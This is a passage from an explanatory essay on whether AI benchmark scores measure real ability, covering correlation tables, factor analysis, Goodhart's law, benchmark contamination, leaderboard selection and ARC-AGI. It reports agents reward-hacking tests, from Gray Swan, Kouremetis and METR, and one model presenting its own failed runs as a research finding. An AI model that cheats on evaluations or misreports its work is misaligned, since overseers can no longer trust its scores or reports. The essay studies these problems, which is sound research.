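| Reading, written | 0.22 | **0.72** | 0.33 | (0.89) |

The numbers in brackets are *reliabilities*, which show how consistent each test is with itself, for instance how closely scores on one half of the questions match scores on the other. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* calls these the reliability diagonal. They should be the highest numbers in the table, because a test should correlate with itself more strongly than with anything else.

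The bold numbers are correlations between tests of the same ability in different formats. They are high, which is convergent evidence, and much higher than the correlations between different abilities in the same format (0.35 and 0.33), which is discriminant evidence. The lowest correlations, 0.25 and 0.22, are between tests that share neither ability nor format. Arithmetic and reading correlate about equally in both formats, as expected if the format makes little difference to what the tests measure.

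Now suppose that the same four tests had produced these results:

| | Arithmetic, multiple choice | Reading, multiple choice | Arithmetic, written | Reading, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Reading, multiple choice | 0.80 | (0.88) | | |
| Arithmetic, written | **0.30** | 0.22 | (0.91) | |
| Reading, written | 0.20 | **0.28** | 0.78 | (0.89) |

A model's score on multiple-choice arithmetic now predicts its score on multiple-choice reading well, but barely predicts its score on written arithmetic. The scores mostly reflect the format. Perhaps some models are good at ruling out silly answers and others are good at explaining themselves. The reliabilities are exactly as high as before, so checking them would not reveal the problem. Someone who had run only the two multiple-choice tests would have seen a correlation of 0.80 and might have concluded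 that a general ability lies behind both arithmetic and reading.

When Campbell and Fiske arranged published results in this way, they often found that the method strongly affected the scores. A language model's score can depend on even more details of the method, including the harness and the required answer format. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed asked for structured answers, such as JSON, a data format with strict punctuation. A model may give the right answer but lose the mark because of a missing bracket.

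The table can only reveal the effect of a method if some of its tests use a different one. If all four tests took their questions from one website, a model trained on that website could do well on all of them, and comparing the four scores would not show why.

### How benchmark authors check their work

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark developers gather evidence of validity. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a language model, then screened out papers that did not introduce a suitable benchmark, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts sorted those by hand and reviewed the 445 that qualified.

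About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Around 61% of the papers treated their target as a combination of several abilities.

Only 16.0% of the papers used a statistical test or estimated the uncertainty when they compared results. Suppose one model answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly and another answers 80. With another 100 questions of the same kind, the order could easily reverse. If a paper reports only the two totals, readers cannot tell whether the first model is better or scored higher by chance.

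Benchmark designers often chose questions for convenience. About 12% of the benchmarks relied entirely on data that was easy to get, and another 27% relied on it in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators and so uses numbers that are manageable by hand. A model's score on it is therefore weak evidence of how well the model will handle large, awkward numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

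Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid. About a third compared it with other benchmarks meant to measure something similar, which is the first step in a convergent check, and about a third compared models with people.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only papers from major conferences, so it leaves out tests that AI companies run privately. Still, the 16% figure for statistical comparisons is so low that it would be worrying even if the true figure were much higher.

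Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark authors should:

1. Define the ability, say what the definition leaves out, and measure any component abilities separately.
2. Control for other skills that affect the score, such as following instructions about format.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range the benchmark is supposed to cover.
4. Explain the weaknesses of any data they reuse.
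5. Prepare for contamination, which happens when test questions end up in a model's training data.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the mistakes that models make.
8. Argue explicitly that the benchmark is valid.

The second recommendation is to test the unwanted skill separately. If a reasoning test depends on knowing some chemistry, the tester can first test each model on that chemistry, to avoid counting ignorance of it as bad reasoning. The advice is practical, and an author could follow most of it within a single benchmark. Convergent and discriminant evidence is harder to get because it requires results from several benchmarks.

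### Why scores rise together

With results for many models on many benchmarks, a researcher can look for patterns across all the correlations. *Factor analysis* is the usual method. It tries to explain the correlations with a small number of hidden variables, called factors. In the simplest version, with only one factor:

score on a benchmark = (loading × factor) + error

Each model has one value of the factor, and each benchmark has a *loading*, which measures how strongly its scores depend on that factor. The error covers everything else, such as lucky guesses and mistakes in the answer key. If every pair of benchmarks correlates strongly, a single factor can account for much of the variation in the table.

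Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes a dominant factor behind the scores. Psychologists found something similar in human test results, and many of them interpret the common factor as general intelligence. The factor in language models can look like general intelligence too.

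But a common factor isn't always an ability. If you gave children aged five to fifteen tests of reading, running and tying shoelaces, the scores would correlate strongly because older children are better at all three. Factor analysis would find a large common factor, which would mostly be age. To find out whether good readers are also good runners, you would have to compare children of the same age.

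For language models, size plays a similar role. A model's size usually means its number of *parameters*, the internal values that training adjusts. Models get better at predicting text as their parameters, training text and computing power increase, and researchers describe this regular improvement with *scaling laws*. Kearns, who co-wrote the review with Bean, argues that size influences benchmark scores so strongly that the common factor often becomes a proxy for size. Human test-takers have no equivalent of a parameter count, so the psychologists' models do not account for one.

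Training data could also produce a common factor. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, and training on more of this text gives a model more examples of nearly every kind of task. A factor that reflected the amount of practice would not be intelligence in Chollet's sense, though it would be compatible with OpenAI's definition of AGI.

Someone who believes in a general ability can reply that size and training cause it. Larger models may well reason better than smaller ones, just as fifteen-year-olds read better than five-year-olds. But "reasoning" and "reading" could still be either one ability in these models or separate abilities that both improve with size.

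Kearns tried to separate a model's size from its ability. Some social scientists had applied ordinary factor analysis, which ignores size, to language models. Some computer scientists had used *observational scaling laws*, which compress a set of benchmark scores into a few numbers and use those in place of size to predict results on other tasks. The compression doesn't separate out measurement error, so the effects of wrongly marked questions, for example, can be mistaken for part of a model's capabilities.

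Kearns's *structured capabilities model* combines the two approaches. In outline:

ability = (effect of size) + (whatever size does not explain)

score = (loading × ability) + error

A language model's size influences its abilities, which partly determine its scores. Kearns fitted this statistical model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, on tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems. It fitted better than ordinary factor analysis on measures that penalise unnecessary complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than observational scaling laws did.

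This is good evidence that size produced much of the common factor in these results. It is weaker evidence about the role of training data, because a parameter count doesn't measure what a model was trained on, and larger models have often been trained on more text. The method would also be hard to apply to the strongest commercial models, since their developers generally keep parameter counts secret.

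### Which tasks a system fails

Factor analysis usually starts from a total for each benchmark, and a total hides which tasks a system got right. *Item response theory*, another method from psychology, works with single questions or tasks. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, apply it to AI systems that play video games. In its general form, the theory gives the chance of success as:

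P = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and c is the chance of success by guessing. The *discrimination*, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. For a question with four options, c is 0.25. If b is 3 and a is 2, a system with an ability of 2 has about a 34% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 62.5% at an ability of 3 and about 91% at 4.

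A task's discrimination parameter, *a*, is sometimes negative, which means that better systems are more likely to fail the task. The task may measure something different from the rest of the benchmark, or its answer key may be wrong. Either way, the tester should review the task.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo also propose a measure of *generality*. Suppose two systems each solve 50 of 100 tasks. One solves the 50 easiest, while the other solves a scattered mixture and fails many easy ones. The first is more general by their measure. They point out that we consider a pocket calculator general at multiplication even though it fails when numbers get too long. We would not say the same of one that could multiply only even numbers.

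All these values depend on which systems and tasks are in the data. If the tester adds much stronger systems, a task that once looked hard may look easy, and the estimates for the other tasks and systems can shift too.

### A benchmark index and real work

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It then compared the index's leading models on work its own staff do, which is a useful check of criterion validity.

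In October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and the study of AI data centres. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would receive. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), people at Epoch graded work by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra against the standards they apply to human colleagues. Both models met 65% of the requirements on average. This does not mean Epoch could hand over 65% of its work, because a manager would have rejected or revised the work on every task, and the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. In one experiment, Astra limited answers to so short a length that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented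 the failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

The next round included newer versions of both models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly level at the top of the index. On the hand-graded work, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. Models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

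Someone who used the index to choose between these two models for Epoch's work would have wrongly treated them as interchangeable. But the index may still be useful. Two models are too few to estimate a correlation, and with so few tasks, a different selection might have produced a smaller gap. The index could also separate strong models from weak ones but rank the top few poorly. Results from October fit that explanation. According to Mantell and Stewart, models with openly available weights struggled even with well-defined tasks, where the best commercial models did fairly well.

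A single number can also hide differences between models. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, broke down an earlier version of the index by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable led in software engineering, 167 to 164, so an employer choosing between them for programming by overall score would have picked the weaker model.

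Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmark results differ from performance on real work. Benchmark designers often choose tasks to compare new models with old ones rather than with people, and they prefer tasks that a computer can grade. Developers also sometimes train models for the benchmarks. At Epoch, the models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks requiring judgement, so a test made of easily graded problems would tend to overstate how well the models do the whole job.

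Epoch's tasks are paid work, so they are more relevant to OpenAI's definition of AGI than to ARC Prize's. However, they come from one small organisation and cover little of the economy.

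## How a score can rise without the ability

The checks in the previous section describe a test only at one moment. A benchmark may track an ability well while nobody cares much about the scores, but badly once companies use those scores to sell their models. Economists and social scientists noticed this problem long before AI developers did.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart was discussing why central banks found it hard to use the money supply to guide policy. Relationships that had held in past data were breaking down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the measures that banks had chosen as targets. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) states what people now call Goodhart's law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart had meant it as an offhand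 joke. The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is stronger than the original, because a measure can lose some of its value and still be useful.

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Donald Campbell, one of the two psychologists behind the multitrait-multimethod table, with noticing the problem first and independently. In a 1970s essay, reprinted as Campbell (2011), Campbell wrote that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and that it will also "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

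One of Campbell's examples is a teaching experiment in Texarkana. Schools there hired contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and paid them according to how much each child's test score rose. An outside evaluator found that the contractors were teaching the answers to final test questions. The scores no longer measured what the children had learned, and the children had spent lessons on the answers. The contractors replied that the agreed goal was, by definition, a better score on that test. This argument is strict operationalism, and most people thought it scandalous. Campbell believed that achievement tests could still be good indicators as long as teachers aimed at general competence.

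### Ability plus error

Nobody has to cheat for a high score to be misleading. A simple model shows why:

S = T + E

S is a system's score, T is the ability the test is supposed to measure, and E is the error, meaning everything else that affects the score on this test. E includes luck and lasting advantages, such as a format that suits the system or questions it has seen before. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the same model with different letters.

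Suppose that many systems take a test. Their abilities average 50 points, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10. The errors average zero and also have a standard deviation of 10. Both follow the normal, bell-shaped curve, and a system's error has nothing to do with its ability. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it is 100 for ability and 100 for error. The expected ability of a system with score S is then:

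expected T = 50 + (100 ÷ (100 + 100)) × (S − 50)

A system that scores 80 is 30 points above average. Its expected ability is 65, so half of its advantage is ability and half is error. If the system took a second test of the same ability, with unrelated errors, we should expect it to score about 65. On a more accurate test, where the error has a standard deviation of 5, the fraction due to ability would be 100 ÷ 125, or 0.8, and a score of 80 would imply an expected ability of 74.

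The gap between the top-ranked system's score and its ability grows when there are more systems to choose from. In the first example, the top-ranked of 20 systems would score about 76 on average and have an ability of about 63. The top-ranked of 1,000 would score about 96 and have an ability of about 73. Choosing from the larger group finds a better system, but its score overstates its ability by about 23 points instead of 13.

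These figures assume a normal curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of heavy optimisation depends on the tail of the error distribution, which is roughly how often very large errors occur. The paper distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

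Suppose the example changes slightly, so that one system in 100, regardless of ability, has seen the answers and gains 60 points from them. The scale has no upper limit. A system that scores 80 has an expected ability of about 65, because hardly any systems with that score have seen the answers. But about 92% of systems that score above 95 have seen them, and the average ability in that group is only about 54. A buyer who insisted on a score above 95 would usually end up with a worse system than one who accepted a score of 80.

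### Four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant separate four ways in which a measure can come apart from a goal, and note that they often occur together.

- *Regressional*: anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects on its error, as with the system that scored 80. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Nobody can avoid this effect, but it is the easiest to correct, because a tester who knows how large the errors tend to be can mark the score down, as the formula above does.
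- *Extremal*: selection pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. An instrument may give readings that are too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so the usual link between its readings and storm damage fails. This is harder to foresee, since readings from ordinary days look fine.
- *Causal*: someone acts on the measure, or on something connected to it, in a way that breaks its link with the goal. A teacher who alters grades raises the measure without teaching anybody anything. A teacher who drills general test-taking skills may raise scores on two tests and make them agree less closely with each other.
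- *Adversarial*: other people or systems respond to the measure in pursuit of their own goals. Campbell describes Soviet factories that had production targets set by weight and so made their heaviest products, such as the largest nails.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Lowering scores to allow for ordinary error, for example, would have done little to stop the contractors in Texarkana from teaching the answers, and would have given them more reason to do so.

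### Leaked questions and faulty marking

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. Each of its 500 tasks starts from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the problem was fixed, and has to write its own fix. Automatic tests that the model cannot see then check the fix. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older version and filtered out the faulty ones.

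In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which raised the question of whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected working fixes. Others checked for features that the description had left out.

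That comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A superb programmer with no inside knowledge and no luck on those tasks would score at most about 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

Some models had prior knowledge of the tasks. The projects are public, and many developers train models on their code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and for one of them its written reasoning included information from release notes that described the later change. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some of the tasks.

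The two faults made each other worse, because the faulty tests marked down good programmers who had never seen the original fix and rewarded models that remembered it. This resembles the extremal variant. While models were still failing many of the sound tasks, a higher score was good evidence of better programming, but models near the top had little left to gain except on tasks where memory helped. OpenAI did not estimate how many points each model gained from memory, so the audit cannot be used to correct the old scores. Epoch AI's guide to the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels it "Flawed".

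OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the top score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated review flagged 27.4% of them, and human engineers flagged 34.1%. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of the 80.3% came from broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, so faulty marking can raise a score as well as lower it.

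### The best of many attempts

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor chooses the better answer. A statistical model turns millions of these votes into a rating for each AI model. Since visitors keep bringing new requests, there is no fixed set of questions to leak.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) also found that the Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately, then publish only the rating of the one they preferred. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories.

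To see how much this could help, they submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the Arena. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap is not surprising. But a company that could publish only the higher rating would gain four places without changing the model. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both strong candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

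The S = T + E model gives a rough estimate of the effect of 27 attempts. A margin of 20 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10. If a company submitted 27 identical copies, each with an independent error with that standard deviation, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. This is regressional Goodhart, and it is also adversarial Goodhart if the company does it on purpose.

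Trying several versions is a normal part of developing a model, and when the versions differ in quality, the winner may well be better. But using the same votes to choose the winner and to report its rating tends to inflate the rating. Collecting new votes after the choice would remove most of this bias. Singh and colleagues recommend a public limit on private versions, for instance three at a time, and a ban on withdrawing results. Several of them work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They had no access to the ratings of Meta's private versions, so they show that selection can inflate a rating but not how much Meta gained from it.

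### Practising the format

Developers also collect data from every private version, because they can see the requests that visitors send to it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 models with openly available weights together received 29.7%.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested how much training on data from Chatbot Arena raises a model's score. It compared versions of one model trained on the same budget, varying only the share of training data that came from the Arena. The versions were scored on ArenaHard, a separate test that uses Arena-style requests and produces rankings close to the Arena's. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. The extra Arena data did little to improve its performance on other tasks.

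A model trained this way has practised answering the sort of requests Arena visitors send in the way they like, though it hasn't necessarily memorised any test question. That may be an improvement for a company that wants a pleasant chatbot, but the higher score is poor evidence of broad ability, since most of the gain disappeared when the task changed. There is a similar question about whether training on artificial ARC-style puzzles carries over to other tasks.

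### Agents that cheat

An AI agent can also raise its own score during a test by breaking the rules or exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Researchers often call this *reward hacking*. It fits the adversarial variant, though the agent doesn't need anything like a human motive, since training that rewards high scores may be enough to cause it.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) also reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

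The differences between models ranked next to each other are uncertain, because Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario only five times. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But sampling error cannot plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although according to Faisal it pays for the public ones itself.

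Someone has to audit the runs behind a benchmark score to find out how many points to take off for cheating. The cheating rate alone isn't enough, because an agent may cheat more on some tasks than on others, and may fail even when it cheats. Kouremetis (2026) did such an audit in *Every Model Cheats*, covering 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time, so more than a third of the passes were suspect. A strict warning against cheating reduced the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to.

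Even after an audit, testers have to decide what to do with the runs in which a model cheated. METR faced this problem in June 2026 when it estimated the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested in the same kind of harness, and the estimate depended heavily on how METR treated those runs:

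| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

None of these treatments measures the model's ability. Counting a run in which the model cheated as a success credits it with work it didn't do. Counting every such run as a failure may make the score too low, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. It relied partly on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

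Testers can also only adjust for the cheating they find. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to review each run and treats its counts as lower bounds, since the reviewer may miss cases. The US standards agency, NIST, had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, which removes false alarms, but it warns that its tool may have missed other cases. A model that cheats more subtly would therefore appear to cheat less in these counts.

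### When training for a test builds the ability

Defenders of benchmarks can reasonably object that people learn by preparing for tests. A student who works through past algebra papers will probably get better at algebra. If a test is good enough, the easiest way to do well on it may be to acquire the ability. A developer who trains for such a test is then doing what its designers hoped. The same question came up in Texarkana. Almost everyone condemned teaching the answers, but Campbell noted that people were still debating whether contractors could fairly tutor children on similar questions from other tests.

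In terms of the model, training can raise T, E or both, and the score shows only their sum. To tell them apart, testers need to see what else improved. Suppose a developer trains a model for a bookkeeping test and its score rises from 50 to 80. These invented figures show what other tests might find in three cases, assuming that the model scored 50 on all of them beforehand:

| Test after training | It memorised the questions | It practised the format | It learned bookkeeping |
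|---|---|---|---|
| The original questions | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| New questions in the same format | 51 | 78 | 79 |
| Bookkeeping in a new format | 50 | 53 | 76 |
| A small firm's real accounts | 50 | 51 | 70 |

New questions expose memorisation, but they don't distinguish a model that knows the subject from one that only knows the format. To do that, the tester has to change the format. For example, the tester could replace multiple-choice accounting questions with a box of a firm's receipts, and use the firm's accounts as an outside check on the model's work.

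If a trained model scores 80 on the old questions and 65 on new ones, the new ones may be harder. To check, testers should give both sets to a version of the model without the extra training, or to other models that had no chance to see the old questions. If those models find the two sets equally hard, a difference in difficulty doesn't explain the trained model's 15-point drop.

Good evidence of this kind is scarce because it takes a lot of work to produce. People have to write and check new questions, and OpenAI's two audits show how badly that can go even with expert reviewers. Real work takes longer to grade, and there is less of it, as Epoch AI found with its 11 tasks. Developers can also train their models to meet an outside criterion. If they knew that buyers would judge them on one firm's accounts, they could train on that firm's old records.

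Even when the evidence of transfer is clear, what the gain means for AGI depends on the definition. If the model needed ten million sets of accounts to learn bookkeeping, the rise in its score could count as ability under OpenAI's definition but as error under Chollet's.

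## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: training for a test of novelty

Most test designers keep their questions secret to stop people practising on them. When Chollet designed ARC in 2019, he also gave every puzzle its own rule, so someone who has studied all the published puzzles should still have to work out the next one from scratch. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, call this the benchmark's defining characteristic. AI systems' scores on these puzzles have since risen from almost zero to more than 90%, and it is unclear how much of the rise came from practice.

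### A puzzle in words

ARC-AGI-1 is the later name for the 2019 collection, and ARC-AGI-2 is a harder collection that ARC Prize released in March 2025. In both, the test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, usually three, and a rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The test-taker then gets a new input grid and has two attempts to produce the output grid with every cell correct.

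Here is an invented puzzle, easier than most of the real ones. Each grid is black except for one or two straight bars.

| | Bars in the input | Bars in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Green, 3 cells long; red, 2 cells long | Green |
| Example 2 | Magenta, 5 cells long; blue, 2 cells long | Magenta |
| Example 3 | Orange, 4 cells long; green, 3 cells long | Orange |
| Test | Blue, 6 cells long; yellow, 2 cells long | ? |

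The longer bar remains in every example, so the answer is the blue bar in its original place, with the yellow one removed. The first example would also fit a rule that keeps green bars, but the third example contradicts that rule.

To solve this puzzle, you have to see a row of blue cells as one object and compare two lengths. Psychologists call such abilities *core knowledge*. They include a sense of objects, simple arithmetic and basic geometry, and children typically acquire them before age four. The puzzles require no other knowledge, such as language or facts about the world. The public training puzzles cover all of the core knowledge needed, which gives a machine the chance to learn it.

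Language models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, with 1 for blue, 2 for red, 3 for green, 4 for yellow, 6 for magenta and 7 for orange. In that form, keeping the bar with the higher digit is a second rule that fits all three examples. It fails on the test grid because it would keep the yellow bar. But if the test had shown a long magenta bar and a short blue one, this rule would have produced the correct answer for the wrong reason.

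### Public and private puzzles

ARC Prize publishes the ARC-AGI-2 training puzzles, and anyone may train a system on them. It uses a further 120 *semi-private* puzzles to rank commercial models. These are unpublished, but ARC Prize has to send them to the companies' servers to run the test, so Chollet and colleagues acknowledge some risk of a leak. ARC Prize keeps the last 120 fully private and uses them to decide an annual contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions.

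Secrecy stops a system from looking up the answers, and two features of the puzzles were meant to stop subtler shortcuts. Each puzzle is unique, so remembering the solution to one should not solve another. Three examples are also too few for the usual machine-learning approach of finding statistical patterns in huge amounts of data.

ARC Prize also checked that people can solve the puzzles. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and between them they solved every one. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize recruited more than 400 people without training. Between two and ten of them tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it. ARC Prize summarises this as humans solving 100% of the tasks, but a typical person could score well below 100%, because a puzzle that eight out of ten people failed would still have qualified. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles also take people longer, averaging about 300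 seconds each against 30 for ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

### Scores from 2020 to 2026

| When | System | Test | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner | ARC-AGI-1, private | About 20% | Not given |
| 2024 | Contest winner | ARC-AGI-1, private | 53.5% | Not given |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, lower setting | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 75.7% | About $17 on public puzzles |
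| November 2025 | Contest winner | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's harness | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 54% | About $31 |
| December 2026 | Contest winner | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25% | Not given |

The winner of the 2020 contest used *program search*. Its developer wrote a library of small operations on grids, and a computer tried combinations of them until one turned every example input into its output. For the puzzle with the bars, the combination "find the objects, sort them by length, keep the first" would work. No deep-learning entry scored above 1% that year, and GPT-3 scored zero. Four years later, GPT-4o scored 5%.

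*Test-time training* broke the pattern in 2024. Developers normally finish training a network before a test begins, but with this method the network keeps learning during the test from the worked examples in the puzzles. Developers can multiply these examples by rotating the grids or swapping colours. The ARChitects (2025), the team that won with this method, also had their system search through many candidate answers instead of accepting its first.

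In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. It was a *reasoning model*, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers and can abandon an idea that isn't working. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, Chollet called the model a genuine breakthrough and said brute force alone did not explain the result.

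The high score was expensive, though. Willison, in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, reports that 400 public puzzles cost $6,677 at the lower computing setting. If cost rises in proportion to computing, the higher setting would have cost about $1.1 million. Estimates vary widely, and Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, puts even the lower setting at $200 a puzzle.

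Scores fell back down with ARC-AGI-2. Contest entries had to run on four modest graphics chips and finish 240 puzzles in 12 hours, an average of three minutes each. The 2025 winners, two NVIDIA researchers, combined test-time training with many computer-generated puzzles. NVIDIA describes their model as a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model, which is small by commercial standards.

Companies had far more to spend. The start-up Poetiq built a harness that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from 81 cents to about $31. Google's high-effort version, Gemini 3 Deep Think, scored 45% at $77.16 per puzzle, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). Poetiq's harness has the model write a program for each puzzle, runs the program, checks the result and has the model fix any errors, according to The Decoder. It then combines several such runs.

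This works well partly because each ARC puzzle includes examples that can be used to check a program. A program that fails on the three examples is certainly wrong, and the model can reject it before using either of its attempts. A request for a good wedding speech doesn't come with a check like that.

Scores rose quickly in 2026. IntuitionLabs gives 69–75% for Claude Opus 4.6, and when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, The Decoder described both older tests as effectively saturated. On 4 December ARC Prize announced that four teams in the 2026 contest had passed 85% on the private puzzles, the threshold for its Grand Prize. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the year's gains to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, and notes that all the winning systems are open source and run offline.

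Leaked answers probably don't explain Chen's result, since the puzzles were private and the system ran offline. But ARC Prize had already described a way to prepare for puzzles that haven't leaked.

### Practising on millions of puzzles

The "ARC-AGI-3" paper sets out a simple procedure:

1. A model generates new puzzles in the ARC style.
2. The model tries to solve them and writes out its reasoning.
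3. A program checks the answers.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning it produced, and the cycle starts again.

This can produce millions of puzzles. ARC Prize calls the result a *dense sampling* of the task space, meaning that the practice puzzles cover nearly every kind of rule the test might use. Suppose the puzzle with the bars were in the private set. No other official puzzle shares its rule, but a few million generated ones would probably include some that delete the smallest square, some that keep the tallest column, and perhaps one that keeps the longest bar. A model trained on all of these would need very little adaptation to solve the private one. Chollet's team could make their own puzzles differ from each other and from anything on the web, but they could not control what a computer would generate later.

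Dense sampling helps most when the private puzzles resemble the public ones. ARC's private puzzles were meant to resemble the public ones so that test-takers could learn the format and the core knowledge from the public set. The percentage of puzzles solved doesn't account for this training, although Chollet's formula would.

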